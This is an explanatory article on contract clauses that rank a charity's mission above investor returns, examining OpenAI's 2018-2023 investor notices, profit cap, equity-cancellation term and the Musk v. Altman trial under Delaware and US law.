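# Contract clauses that put a charity's mission above investor returns

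## Charities, investors and operating agreements

A mission-priority clause is a term in a company's governing contract that puts a charitable purpose before the owners' profit. Charities write such clauses when they raise private money through a company they control. The best-known example comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which began in 2015 as a Delaware charity and took investors' money through companies under it. Until October 2025, OpenAI told those investors in writing that its mission came first. The legal force of such a promise depends mostly on Delaware company and partnership law, though federal tax law and state charity law also affect it.

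### Why a charity needs a company

An ordinary corporation raises money by selling shares, which give the buyer part of any profit the directors pay out and, usually, a vote on who the directors are. A charity can sell neither. OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit corporation without stock, so it had no owners or shareholders, as the economist Luigi Zingales explained in *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), an episode about the company on the podcast Capitalisn't. Fried and Reiter (2026) note in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that OpenAI's certificate of incorporation gives the directors alone the right to elect and remove one another.

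Under federal tax law, a charity that wants exemption under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code cannot offer outside investors a share of its profits. None of its net earnings may go to "private shareholders or individuals", meaning people with a personal stake in what it does. The IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 3-8* (2025) gives dividends as an example of a forbidden payment. Under that guide, any such payment disqualifies the charity from exemption, however good its work. The charity may still pay reasonable salaries and a fair price for what it buys.

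That prohibition applies to the charity's own earnings. A company is a separate legal person with its own owners, so a charity can form one, keep control of it, and have it sell interests to investors. The company pays the investors their return and passes the charity's share of the profit to the charity. OpenAI (2019) said it took investors because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and because it wanted to offer employees something like the equity they would get at a startup.

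Foundations and trusts have long controlled businesses, and most of these businesses never need a mission-priority clause. Fried and Reiter name Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia as companies that are controlled by a mission-driven entity and have no outside investors. Hershey and Novo Nordisk do have outside investors, but Fried and Reiter judge that the controlling entities' missions fit well with what those investors want. The Hershey Trust, for example, supports a school with the company's dividends, so it also benefits from chocolate sales. Conflict arises when a company has outside investors and a mission that may require it to give up a large profit or withdraw its product.

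### Limited liability companies and limited partnerships

Delaware offers two kinds of business entity that leave nearly everything to contract, and OpenAI used both.

The owners of a limited liability company, or LLC, are called members, and they risk only what they put in. The Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* defines a member's interest as a share of the profits and losses and a right to distributions, which are payments out of the company's assets. The right to manage the business is separate. By default, the members manage it, with votes weighted by their shares of the profits, and decisions require more than 50 percent of the vote. But the members can agree to have a manager instead, chosen in any way they like. The manager may be a person or another company and need not own any part of the business. Investors can therefore be entitled to nine-tenths of the profits without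 any power to replace the people in charge.

The operating agreement sets out these arrangements. It binds every member and manager, including those who never signed it. It may give rights to people who are not parties to it and set penalties for a manager who breaks it. It is usually private, because Delaware requires a company to file only a certificate of formation, which contains little detail. Fried and Reiter note that OpenAI did not file its operating agreement publicly.

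A limited partnership is an older form that divides the roles in a similar way. The Delaware Code requires at least one general partner and at least one limited partner. The general partner runs the business and is liable for its debts. The limited partners contribute money. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 17-303 Liability to third parties* (2019), they are not liable for those debts unless they take part in controlling the business, and even then only to outsiders who reasonably took them for general partners. Because the general partner is liable for the debts, organisers commonly use an LLC as the general partner. The Delaware Code's *Limited Partnerships* chapter allows a general partner to join without contributing any capital. A partnership agreement governs a limited partnership as an operating agreement governs an LLC.

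An LLC or limited partnership appeals to a charity because the charity can sell the rights to most of the profits and still manage the business. In an ordinary corporation, the stockholders elect the directors, so selling most of the stock usually means giving up control.

### One set of directors, two duties

Whoever holds that position takes on a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit. Lawyers treat loyalty as the stricter of the two requirements. A loyal manager puts the beneficiary's interests ahead of the manager's own and those of anyone else the manager would like to help.

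If an operating agreement does not address fiduciary duties, the Delaware Code applies the general rules of law and equity, under which the manager of an LLC owes duties of loyalty and care to the company and its members. Alexi's legal research memo *What fiduciary duties does a general partner owe to a limited partner* (2023) cites the Delaware case *Gotham Partners v. Hallwood* for the rule that a general partner also owes both duties to the partnership and the other partners, subject to the partnership agreement. A charity's directors instead owe their duties to the nonprofit itself in light of its charitable purposes, as Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz explain in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024).

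An invented example shows how a charity's mission can conflict with investor returns. A charity exists to bring safe drinking water to poor villages. Its engineers design a cheap filter, and the charity forms an LLC to make it. Investors pay $10 million for 40 percent of the profits, and the charity keeps 60 percent. The operating agreement names the charity's three directors as the LLC's managers and contains nothing about villages. Two years later, a maker of expensive kitchen fittings offers $50 million for exclusive rights to the design, which it would sell only in rich cities. If the managers refuse, they expect the company to earn about $5 million in all by selling filters to villages at little more than cost.

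The investors would receive $20 million if the directors accept the sale and $2 million if they refuse. As managers, the three directors owe loyalty to the company and its members, and no clause in the contract puts the villagers ahead of a better price. But they are also directors of the charity, and in that role they owe loyalty to its purpose. One of them could reasonably argue that selling serves the purpose better, because the charity's $30 million share would pay for many wells, and that argument might win. But suppose the three conclude that no other filter is nearly as cheap and that a sale would leave the villages worse off. Their duty to the purpose then requires them to refuse, which costs the investors $18 million for a cause they never agreed to fund. Courts give managers wide latitude over ordinary business decisions, but much less when the managers are also serving someone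 else's interests.

The directors could appoint other people as managers in their place. That would spare them personally, but outsiders with a duty to the investors would then run the LLC, and the charity would lose the control it formed the LLC to keep.

Something close to this happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of the staff threatened to leave. Fried and Reiter recount that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. Kwon's position would be hard to fault at an ordinary company, but the director was thinking as a director of a charity. OpenAI's own account of its structure favoured the director's view. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*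 (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) quotes a page from OpenAI's website saying that each director's fiduciary duties served the mission and that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was humanity, not investors. But a web page is not a contract, and a charity cannot cancel what its company owes to investors without their agreement.

### What a mission-priority clause changes

A mission-priority clause records that agreement. Suppose the filter company's operating agreement had stated from the start that the company exists to bring safe water to poor villages, and that its managers must put this purpose ahead of profit when the two conflict. The investors would have known this when they bought in, and might have paid less. The three directors would not face conflicting duties, because loyalty to the company would mean serving the same purpose they serve at the charity.

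Whether a mission-first clause works depends on what it permits, what it requires, and who can sue over it, and a clause can succeed on one of these points and fail on the others.

If the managers turn down the $50 million and the investors sue, the managers will cite the clause's permission as a defence. Delaware law supports this defence because an operating agreement may restrict or even eliminate fiduciary duties.

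Suppose the managers take the $50 million. The sale breaches the agreement only if the clause requires them to put villages first, not if it merely allows them to. A statement of the company's purpose can be read either way, and much of the argument over real clauses is about which reading is right.

Even when a breach is clear, only someone with standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, can sue over it. The investors have just received $20 million and are unlikely to complain. The charity has a grievance, but the three people who would have to authorise its lawsuit approved the sale. The villagers have lost the most but are not parties to the contract. Delaware law would have let the drafters give them rights under it, but the villagers have only the rights that the agreement sets out. The state attorney general supervises charities and can hold the charity's directors to account,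 but has no general authority over how a private company treats its stated purpose.

Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by a former OpenAI employee, nonprofit lawyers and a law professor against OpenAI's plans to restructure, built its case on this last point. In a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the campaigners argued that OpenAI's promise was enforceable because the operating agreement put the mission first and the nonprofit also had full management control of the company. The attorneys general could oversee the nonprofit's board and, through it, the company. If the nonprofit lost control, the same words could stay in the contract, but no public official would be able to enforce them. The signatories were advocates, and they acknowledged that the full operating agreement was not public, so their account of its requirements relies on excerpts. Their reasoning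 about control holds without the missing pages, and it implies that a charity that gives up management control weakens its mission clause even if the wording stays the same.

### OpenAI's chain of control, 2019 to 2025

The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., was at the top of the structure and had a self-electing board. It wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, which Aprill and colleagues describe as both the general partner of OpenAI LP, a limited partnership in which outside investors and employees held their interests, and the manager of an operating LLC. The partnership owned most of that LLC, and Microsoft held a minority interest. Through OpenAI GP LLC, the nonprofit's board governed each company in the chain, whatever share of the profits other people held.

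Published accounts differ on the details. OpenAI's 2019 announcement described the nonprofit itself as the general partner and did not mention OpenAI GP LLC. This makes little difference to control, since the nonprofit owned all of OpenAI GP LLC. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes a holding company that, by September 2025, pooled the interests of the nonprofit, the employees and the investors. Fried and Reiter put Microsoft's holding in the operating company at 49 percent, while Fan and Nguyen describe a right to as much as half of the financial returns, up to a limit, instead of traditional equity. These two descriptions differ less than they seem to, because an interest in an LLC is by definition a share of its profits and distributions.

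OpenAI also restricted directors with money at stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's board could hold interests in the partnership at any one time, and only directors without such interests could vote where the mission and the limited partners' interests might conflict, including on payouts. This addressed directors' financial conflicts but not their conflict of duties, since a director with no money in the partnership was still helping to run a business that had investors. The overlap of people continued after the chain ended in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit corporation whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' interests). According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all but one of the nonprofit's directors were also to sit on the new company's board.

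Investors and employees were at the bottom of the old chain. Their returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the first round of investors, and anything beyond the cap belonged to the nonprofit. They had no control over the nonprofit's board. OpenAI gave them paperwork that set out these terms and opened with a large purple box.

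## What OpenAI's investor agreements said

OpenAI wrote the purple box before it had formed the partnership that investors would buy into. On 31 August 2018, Altman emailed Elon Musk a term sheet, a short summary of the terms on offer to investors. Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had left the nonprofit's board that February. OpenAI LP did not exist until 19 September, according to OpenAI's (2025) counterclaims against Musk.

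By then Musk had sued OpenAI and its leaders, and his lawsuit made the email public as trial exhibits 236 and 827. *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (The Verge, 2026) quotes its main terms. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026). The trial therefore ended without a ruling on what the term sheet's mission language required.

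### The 2018 term sheet

In a box at the top of the term sheet, OpenAI warned investors that they could lose their money and would be wise to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation". In the terms below the box, it wrote that "our duty to these principles" and to its mission came before any obligation to make a profit. It told investors that it might never make a profit and was "under no obligation to do so". It could also reinvest all of its cash flow in research and development "without any obligation to the Limited Partners".

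Under another term, the fiduciary duties of the nonprofit's directors "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit, not to the Limited Partners". This addresses the problem of directors who serve both a charity and a business with investors. A limited partner who accepted the term could hardly complain later that a director had been disloyal to the limited partners. But the term covers only the directors, and leaves open what the general partner, a separate legal person, owed to the people whose money it managed. Neither of the notices OpenAI used in 2023 repeats the term.

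A term sheet is normally not binding until the parties sign a full agreement, so it is mainly useful as evidence of what OpenAI wanted investors to understand. Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money, was not much struck by the mission language. In an email that became exhibit 828, he called the proposal a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" and thought it would be hard to argue that investors would not focus on their returns. According to The Verge's live coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, Musk testified that he had not read the whole document, which apparently ran to four pages.

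### The notice in later agreements

When OpenAI announced the partnership in March 2019, it published a picture of the box and said that its paperwork for investors and employees started with boxes like it. The duty to the mission now belonged to the general partner. OpenAI also said that every investor and employee signed an agreement putting the Charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI had published the Charter, a statement of principles, in April 2018. Under one of its commitments, OpenAI was willing to avoid a competitive race by merging with another organisation that shared its values, even if its investors then received nothing.

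OpenAI formed OpenAI Global, LLC on 28 December 2022 and converted OpenAI LP into an LLC called OpenAI OpCo on 23 January 2023. The notice moved into the new operating agreements, including that of Aestas, LLC, the holding company that handled OpenAI's equity. The cover of Aestas's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023), dated 10 April, has a version of the notice under the heading "Important". OpenAI Global's notice, which OpenAI displayed on its website, is almost identical but begins with the donation warning missing from the Aestas cover.

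| Text | Date | Who owes the duty to the mission | Who has no claim on reinvested cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term sheet for OpenAI LP | August 2018 | "We" | Limited partners |
| OpenAI LP notice | March 2019 | The general partner | Limited partners |
| Aestas, LLC notice | April 2023 | "The Company" (Aestas) | Members |
| OpenAI Global, LLC notice | By mid-2023 | "The Company" (OpenAI Global) | Members |

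### What each part of the notice does

According to the 2023 Aestas and OpenAI Global notices, the company exists to advance the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) "is developed and benefits all of humanity". OpenAI uses AGI to mean AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. The mission does not specify who has to develop AGI, so a board could merge OpenAI into a rival, or even close it, and still argue that it was serving the company's purpose. That fits the view of the director who told Kwon in 2023 that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission.

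The notice then states that the company's duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles must "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". This is the only part of the notice that places a duty on anyone, but it provides no test for when the mission and profit conflict and no penalty for putting profit first.

OpenAI then denied that there was any obligation to make a profit. The priority sentence matters only if that denial fails, and lawyers often draft this way as a precaution. If a court decided that the company owed its members some effort to make money despite the denial, the priority sentence would still rank that effort below the mission.

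Finally, the company is free to reinvest "any or all" of its cash flow in research and development "and/or related expenses". The wording doesn't tie this freedom to the mission. If OpenAI had spent all its earnings for ten years on a better shopping assistant, its members would have received no distributions, and the reinvestment sentence would have protected the managers from their complaints. Whether the assistant helped to bring about safe AGI would matter only under the priority sentence.

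So most of the notice protects OpenAI's management against investors who want more money. Someone complaining that OpenAI had pursued profit at the mission's expense would have to rely on the priority sentence, perhaps supported by the statement of purpose.

OpenAI described the clause as an obligation. Not For Private Gain quoted a page on OpenAI's website stating that the "primacy of the mission above all is encoded in the operating agreement". In a 2025 federal court filing, OpenAI called the partnership "bound to pursue the nonprofit's mission". It was defending itself against the charge that it had abandoned that mission, so it had good reason to make the commitment sound firm. Still, after saying this in court, OpenAI would find it awkward to argue later that the clause only permitted the partnership to pursue the mission.

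### Who owes the duty

The changes in the table matter because a duty is worth most when it falls on whoever makes the decisions. In August 2018, "we" could have meant the nonprofit, the planned partnership or its future general partner. That ambiguity hardly matters in a summary for investors, but a contract must identify who owes the duty so that someone can be held in breach of it.

The 2019 notice gave the general partner a duty to put the mission before profit. The general partner decided whether to release a product, accept an offer or pay a distribution, so it would breach its own duty if it put profit first. OpenAI's announcement was less precise than the notice, because its main text assigned the "primary fiduciary obligation" to the partnership instead.

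In the 2023 notices the duty belongs to "the Company", which can act only through its manager. If the manager of OpenAI Global had accepted a lucrative contract that clearly harmed the mission, a critic would have to show first that the company had broken its duty, and then that the manager was answerable for making it do so. Under the 2019 wording, the critic would not have needed the second step. An investor suing because the manager had turned the contract down would gain much less from the change, since the manager could reply that it was carrying out the company's duty.

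The drafters may not have intended this. They had to replace "general partner" when the partnership became an LLC, and "manager" was the obvious equivalent. The Aestas agreement uses "manager" elsewhere, such as for the party that decides who may sell units in an organised sale. But it also gives "the Company" a long list of decisions to make in its "sole and absolute discretion", which suggests that the drafters often wrote "the Company" when they meant whoever was running it. On that reading, the duty falls on the manager. Whether the clause binds the managers depends on more than this word, but the word makes the question harder to answer than it was in 2019.

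Aestas was a holding company and did no AI research, yet under its notice it had a duty to the mission and was free to reinvest OpenAI Global's cash flow as well as its own. This makes practical sense only because OpenAI GP LLC, the nonprofit's wholly owned subsidiary, managed both companies.

The signature page also shows how little the members had to do with the wording. Altman signed for the manager as chief executive of OpenAI GP LLC. He signed in the same capacity for the existing members and those listed in the agreement's schedule, because OpenAI GP LLC was their attorney-in-fact, meaning it had authority to sign for them. Members may well have agreed to that arrangement in earlier paperwork, but they didn't negotiate this version of the notice.

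### Cover notices and Section 6.4

The Aestas notice is on the cover, just above warnings that no regulator has approved the interests, that the company has not registered them and that the buyer cannot freely resell them. A cover notice of this kind informs the buyer, while the operative terms in the numbered body of the agreement set out who must do what, under what conditions and with what result.

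The notice could still matter in court. If a section is unclear, a judge can read the cover as evidence of what the parties meant, and an investor who received the notice would struggle to claim surprise if OpenAI paid no distributions. But if a numbered section contradicted the cover, the section would usually prevail, because courts tend to prefer specific terms to general ones.

One of the securities warnings on the cover refers buyers to Section 7 for further restrictions on transfers, without describing them. Section 7, which is public, bars members from transferring an interest without the company's consent. It also voids any transfer that would have one of nine listed consequences, including a breach of the law or an increase in the number of holders above 2,000.

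The mission notice also ends by referring to Section 6.4 "for additional details", but that section is missing from the public copy of the Aestas agreement. The copy skips from the cover to the end of Section 6.14, continues through Section 7 and then skips to the signatures. OpenAI Global's notice also refers to a Section 6.4, so the two agreements probably came from the same template.

Going by The Verge's descriptions, none of the exhibits released in the Musk trial on 29 and 30 April 2026 is an operating agreement or a full partnership agreement. Every version of Section 6.4 still appears to be unpublished, along with most of the Aestas agreement and nearly all of the agreements for OpenAI LP and OpenAI Global.

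It is unclear from the cover notice whether Section 6.4 requires the manager to put the mission first or only protects a manager who chooses to, and whether it names who decides that profit and mission conflict. The notice also relies on the Charter without specifying whether a rewritten Charter would count. Confident descriptions of the clause, including those by its strongest defenders, are based on this notice and OpenAI's own accounts of the clause.

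### The profit cap and the voting rule

Other terms in the agreements affected how often the mission and the investors' interests would clash. The best known is the cap on returns, which OpenAI negotiated in advance with each limited partner. The first round's cap was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds.

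A cap reduces the conflict between profit and mission only once investors have reached it. Until then, they benefit from further profit like any other investor. Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever estimated in 2018 that developing AGI would take $10 billion. If OpenAI had raised all of that on first-round terms, investors could have collected $1 trillion before any excess reached the nonprofit. Lower multiples would have reduced that figure, but OpenAI would still have needed enormous profits before the cap took effect. At any ordinary level of success, only the sentence giving the mission priority protected it from the investors' interests.

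The cap set the most an investor could receive but guaranteed no minimum, and the reinvestment sentence allowed OpenAI to pay investors nothing. As Fortune (2025) reported, investors also had no voting rights over management decisions, so they could not vote for a payout. In April 2025 OpenAI told the court that the capped-profit structure was still in place. The following month it announced that it would move to ordinary stock, as part of the restructuring that also replaced the clause.

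Directors with a financial stake could not vote on conflicts or on payouts, so directors who would receive none of the cash decided whether to distribute or reinvest it. Only a minority of the board could hold stakes, which meant at most three of its eight members in March 2019.

The test was ownership, however, so a chief executive without a stake could vote on payouts even though his job and reputation depended on the business. Altman wrote in his August 2018 email that he did not plan to take equity because he liked being "completely unconflicted", but that he might want it if OpenAI turned out to be building something valuable that was not AGI. In that case the business would be making money without achieving its main purpose, and the directors' independence would matter a great deal.

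Another director, Reid Hoffman, had a charitable foundation that was among the first investors. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement whether a foundation's stake counted as the director's own. It also did not say who decided whether a conflict existed, and therefore when the rule applied.

### Section 7.5, a term with exact penalties

Employees also held equity, and the Aestas agreement gave them few ways to turn it into cash. They could wait for distributions, which the company had no obligation to make, or ask for consent to a transfer. They could also sell vested units (those they had earned by staying) in a tender offer, an organised sale in which the manager set the price and decided who could take part.

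Units vested over four years, a quarter after the first year and the rest in equal monthly instalments. Once an employee left, the company could require them to withdraw as a member. Under Section 7.5(c), they then had 60 days to sign a general release, giving up their legal claims against the company and its other members. If they did not sign, their units, including vested ones, would be "cancelled and reduced to zero". They would also have to repay any distribution that the cancellation meant they should not have received.

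An employee who left after exactly two years, with half of their units vested, kept that half only if they signed the release within 60 days. Otherwise, they kept nothing. The same deadline applied to the estate of a member who died. The terms also listed claims that the release could not take away, such as those over things the company did after the member had left.

The mission notice is far less precise. It includes no deadline, no event that triggers the duty and no consequence for a breach. This is partly because it is much easier to tell whether someone has signed a form than whether a product launch serves humanity. But the drafters could have specified who would judge a conflict, or required the manager to record its reasons. If they did so in Section 6.4, the public has not seen it.

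The release in Section 7.5(c) also affected the mission notice, because it covered "all matters relating to the Company" up to the member's departure. An employee who left because they thought OpenAI was putting profit first had to give up any claim against the company over that or lose their equity. Employees were among the members most likely to care about the mission and to know when the company had neglected it.

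The term became public in May 2024, when the news site Vox reported on OpenAI's exit papers. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Kelsey Piper's report that the papers barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Altman responded that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that he had not known what was happening. Vox then published the Aestas agreement with his signature on it, Business Insider reported. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

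In a message to employees that leaked to Vox, Kwon acknowledged that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Yet a departing employee had received a termination letter, with Kwon's signature, that required signing a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units".

On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed a departure agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also promised to remove non-disparagement terms from its standard departure papers. Quartz reported that OpenAI would release former employees from existing non-disparagement terms unless those terms were mutual.

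OpenAI's message to former employees was a promise about its own conduct. Section 7.5(c) automatically cancelled units if no release arrived in time, so OpenAI was agreeing not to rely on a term of its own contract. Removing that term would have required an amendment.

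## What it means to call an investment a donation

The units that OpenAI's employees could lose under Section 7.5 were property they could sometimes sell. Outside investors bought the same general kind of property, but OpenAI advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". This advice did not change what they owned, but it weakened some complaints they might later bring.

### Why the money was not a gift

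In *Commissioner v. Duberstein* (1960), the US Supreme Court described a gift as something given out of "detached and disinterested generosity". It applied a more practical test for charitable deductions in *United States v. American Bar Endowment* (1986). Lawyers had bought insurance through a charity, which kept the refunds that would otherwise have gone to them, and they wanted to deduct that part of their premiums. The Court refused because a taxpayer who gets something in return must show that they intentionally paid more than it was worth, and the lawyers had not.

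OpenAI's investors received a right to share in profits, up to a cap. Suppose an investor who admired the mission had knowingly paid $10 million for an interest worth $7 million. The extra $3 million looks like a gift under the 1986 test, but the investor could not deduct it, because only gifts to charities and other bodies on a short statutory list are deductible. OpenAI LP was not on that list. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2020) classed it as a related organisation taxable as a partnership.

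The nonprofit classed OpenAI GP LLC differently, as a "disregarded entity", which the IRS treats as part of its owner. Under a 2012 IRS notice, a gift to a disregarded entity wholly owned by a US charity counts as a gift to the charity. In principle, then, a supporter could have made a deductible gift to OpenAI GP LLC, whereas money paid to OpenAI LP bought an interest and was not deductible.

Few people donated on the scale OpenAI needed. The nonprofit reported contributions of $33.6 million for 2019 and $2.7 million for 2020. Microsoft alone agreed to invest $1 billion in 2019, according to Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight*.

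An investor also has rights that a donor lacks. Under the Delaware Code, a member who becomes entitled to a distribution is a creditor of the company for that amount. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) let the company buy out some holders, including members who had left, for cash equal to the "Fair Market Value" of their interest. A charity has no reason to put a market value on a past donation, because the donor owns nothing for the charity to buy back.

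A donor may be able to complain that a charity has spent a gift on something other than the gift's purpose, but an investor has to rely on the contract. The donation warning does not create a charitable trust over the investor's money, because courts look for a clear intention to create a trust and "it would be wise to view" is only advice.

Musk, by contrast, gave the nonprofit about $38 million and received no financial interest in return. The Verge lists letters from March and June 2017 in which an OpenAI official acknowledged gifts of $5 million each. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* reports that OpenAI's lawyer asked him at trial about the tax deductions. But Musk had no contract setting terms for his gifts. He testified that he had relied on OpenAI's founding mission and its corporate charter, and said, "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," according to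 Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026).

### The warning as a risk disclosure

US securities law forbids sellers from misleading investors about anything important. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, an investor usually cannot sue over a hopeful prediction if the seller's documents contained a specific warning that it might not come true, because a reasonable investor would have read the two together.

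The best-known example is *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation* (1993). Investors had bought $675 million of bonds to finance the Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The prospectus stated a belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but also warned that the casino had no operating history and might not earn enough. When it didn't, the bondholders sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case. The court stressed that a vague, all-purpose warning would not have been enough.

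Congress added a similar protection for forward-looking statements in 1995 but excluded offerings by partnerships and LLCs, so OpenAI would have had to rely on the courts' version.

Suppose OpenAI had told a venture fund in 2019 that it expected to pay distributions within five years, and then paid none. The fund would have a weak case, because OpenAI warned in the purple box that it might never make a profit and could reinvest all its cash. The warning would not protect OpenAI if it had lied about having a signed contract with a large customer, since the doctrine covers predictions and not existing facts. Nor would it protect OpenAI if the board had secretly decided never to pay anyone, because a seller who warns that something may happen, while knowing that it will, is misleading the buyer.

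The donation sentence gives investors little specific warning. Any startup could warn of high risk and lost capital, and "in the spirit of a donation" is vivid but names no particular danger. Most of the specific warnings are about profit and reinvestment. But OpenAI ended the donation sentence with another, that nobody could be sure what money would be good for in a "post-AGI world". This risk is unusual because it would arise if OpenAI succeeded. The company could build AGI and pay investors everything it owed them, and the money might be of little use.

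Taken literally, the sentence might suggest that securities law did not apply. Under the Supreme Court's test for an investment contract, set out in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946), buyers must expect profits from other people's work, and a donor expects none. OpenAI did not take that position with Aestas. The agreement's cover states that the interests were unregistered, the kind of notice a company prints when it believes it is selling securities.

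The warning could also affect how a court reads the contract. In *SI Management v. Wininger* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court held that when a general partner writes a partnership agreement alone, courts should read unclear terms against that partner and in line with what investors would reasonably expect. OpenAI's investors could use this rule if a term about distributions were ambiguous, but OpenAI could cite the boxed warning at the front of the papers as evidence that no reasonable investor expected a payout. The rule would be less helpful to an investor such as Microsoft, which could negotiate its own terms.

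Investors might also appeal to the implied covenant, a promise of good faith and fair dealing that Delaware law reads into every such agreement. Delaware courts use it to fill gaps with terms the parties would have agreed to when they signed, but not to rescue someone from a bad bargain. An investor would probably lose by arguing that OpenAI had implicitly promised some distributions, but would have a stronger case if the managers had quietly paid the spare cash to themselves. Investors who read in the box that the money might go into research would not have expected the managers to take it.

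### Did investors price the interests as gifts?

"You should never expect a profit" can mean that a profit is unlikely, or that the investment would not make money on average. An investor who puts in $10 million under the first-round cap of 100 times might see a 2 percent chance of reaching the cap and a 98 percent chance of losing everything. By that estimate, the investor will probably lose the money, but the average outcome is 2 percent of $1 billion, or $20 million, which is twice the stake. Venture capitalists routinely make bets like this, so someone could take the donation warning seriously and still be investing for profit.

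The caps look like compensation for the risk of such a bet. OpenAI first considered a lower one: in March 2018 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk, told him that Altman was considering a cap of 50 times for four or five large companies, which seemed willing to invest "just for access reasons", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. When OpenAI announced the 100-times cap a year later, it called the figure "commensurate with the risks in front of us". TechCrunch thought a cap of 10 or 20 times might have achieved many of the same goals, and described the higher figure as an incentive for investors who would accept more risk.

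By 2021 Altman put the cap in "single digits", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. If returns are capped at 100 times the investment, an investor who loses everything on failure needs at least a 1 percent chance of success to break even on average, ignoring the years of waiting. With a cap of nine times, the chance has to be about 11 percent. Investors accepted a lower cap as OpenAI's prospects improved, as one would expect of people weighing risk against return, whereas a donor would have had no reason to negotiate a multiple.

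OpenAI's valuations support the same conclusion. A valuation is the price of the whole company implied by what investors pay for a part of it. In October 2022 Musk texted Altman that he was "disturbed to see OpenAI with a $20B valuation", and attached a press report about OpenAI's talks with Microsoft. In April 2025 OpenAI raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, according to an article by Rose Chan Loui in ProMarket. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the valuation was $852 billion by the trial in spring 2026.

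These figures are not equally good evidence. The last one came after OpenAI had moved to ordinary stock, so it can't be used to judge how investors valued an interest sold with a donation warning. The 2025 price partly reflected investors' hope that the old terms would be removed. Chan Loui explains that OpenAI might have had to return $20 billion of that round if it did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI had already written in December 2024 that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Donors do attach conditions to large gifts, but a donor would not normally require the charity to either improve the donor's own chance of a profit or return the money.

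Some early investors may have come closer to the spirit of the warning. Hoffman's charitable foundation was one of them, and tax law calls a foundation's investment "program-related" if its main purpose is charitable and profit is not a significant aim. OpenAI's announcement did not describe the foundation's stake in those terms. In January 2018, before the partnership existed, Brockman emailed Musk that the people he and Sutskever had been talking to had an "appetite for donations" and a "very large appetite for investments". OpenAI created the partnership because it could raise far more from investors than from donors, though many of the investors and donors were apparently the same people.

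In a draft reply to Musk's 2022 text, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". Such a term would have made the comparison with a donation much stronger, but the phrase is not in the reply as The Verge quotes it, and none of the published notices mentions such a power. If the contracts included this power, the nonprofit's board could have wiped out every investor's stake for the sake of the mission, and investors evidently thought that unlikely enough to put in billions anyway.

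### The purple box at Musk's trial

On 6 March 2019, five days before OpenAI announced the partnership, Altman emailed Musk a draft of the announcement. He wrote that all investors were clear "that they should never expect a profit". Two lines later he reported that potential investors in the next round "seem to like" the structure, then mentioned talks about a multi-billion-dollar investment.

At the trial in 2026, Musk's lawyer used the email as evidence that Musk had been reassured. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* quotes the email as directing Musk to the "purple box below". Musk testified, "I assumed he meant what he said." He said he had read only the bolded warning about a donation in the 2018 term sheet and "did not read the fine print". By his account, he had no reason to think that OpenAI was abandoning its charitable purpose, since even its investors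 were supposed to think of themselves as donors.

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, used the same term sheet to argue that Musk had notice of the plan, since it described a business with limited partners who could earn returns. Savitt asked Musk to identify any message from 2018 or 2019 in which he had objected, and brought up a deposition in which Musk had said several times that he did not think he had read the term sheet or looked at it closely, according to The Verge's *Did Musk even read the OpenAI term sheet?* (2026). Altman testified that he had also gone through documents about the plan with Musk in person before emailing the term sheet, Lopatto (2026) reported. Notice mattered because OpenAI argued that Musk had sued too late. The time limit for a claim can start when a person should have discovered the problem, so having the term sheet could count against Musk even if he had not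 read it.

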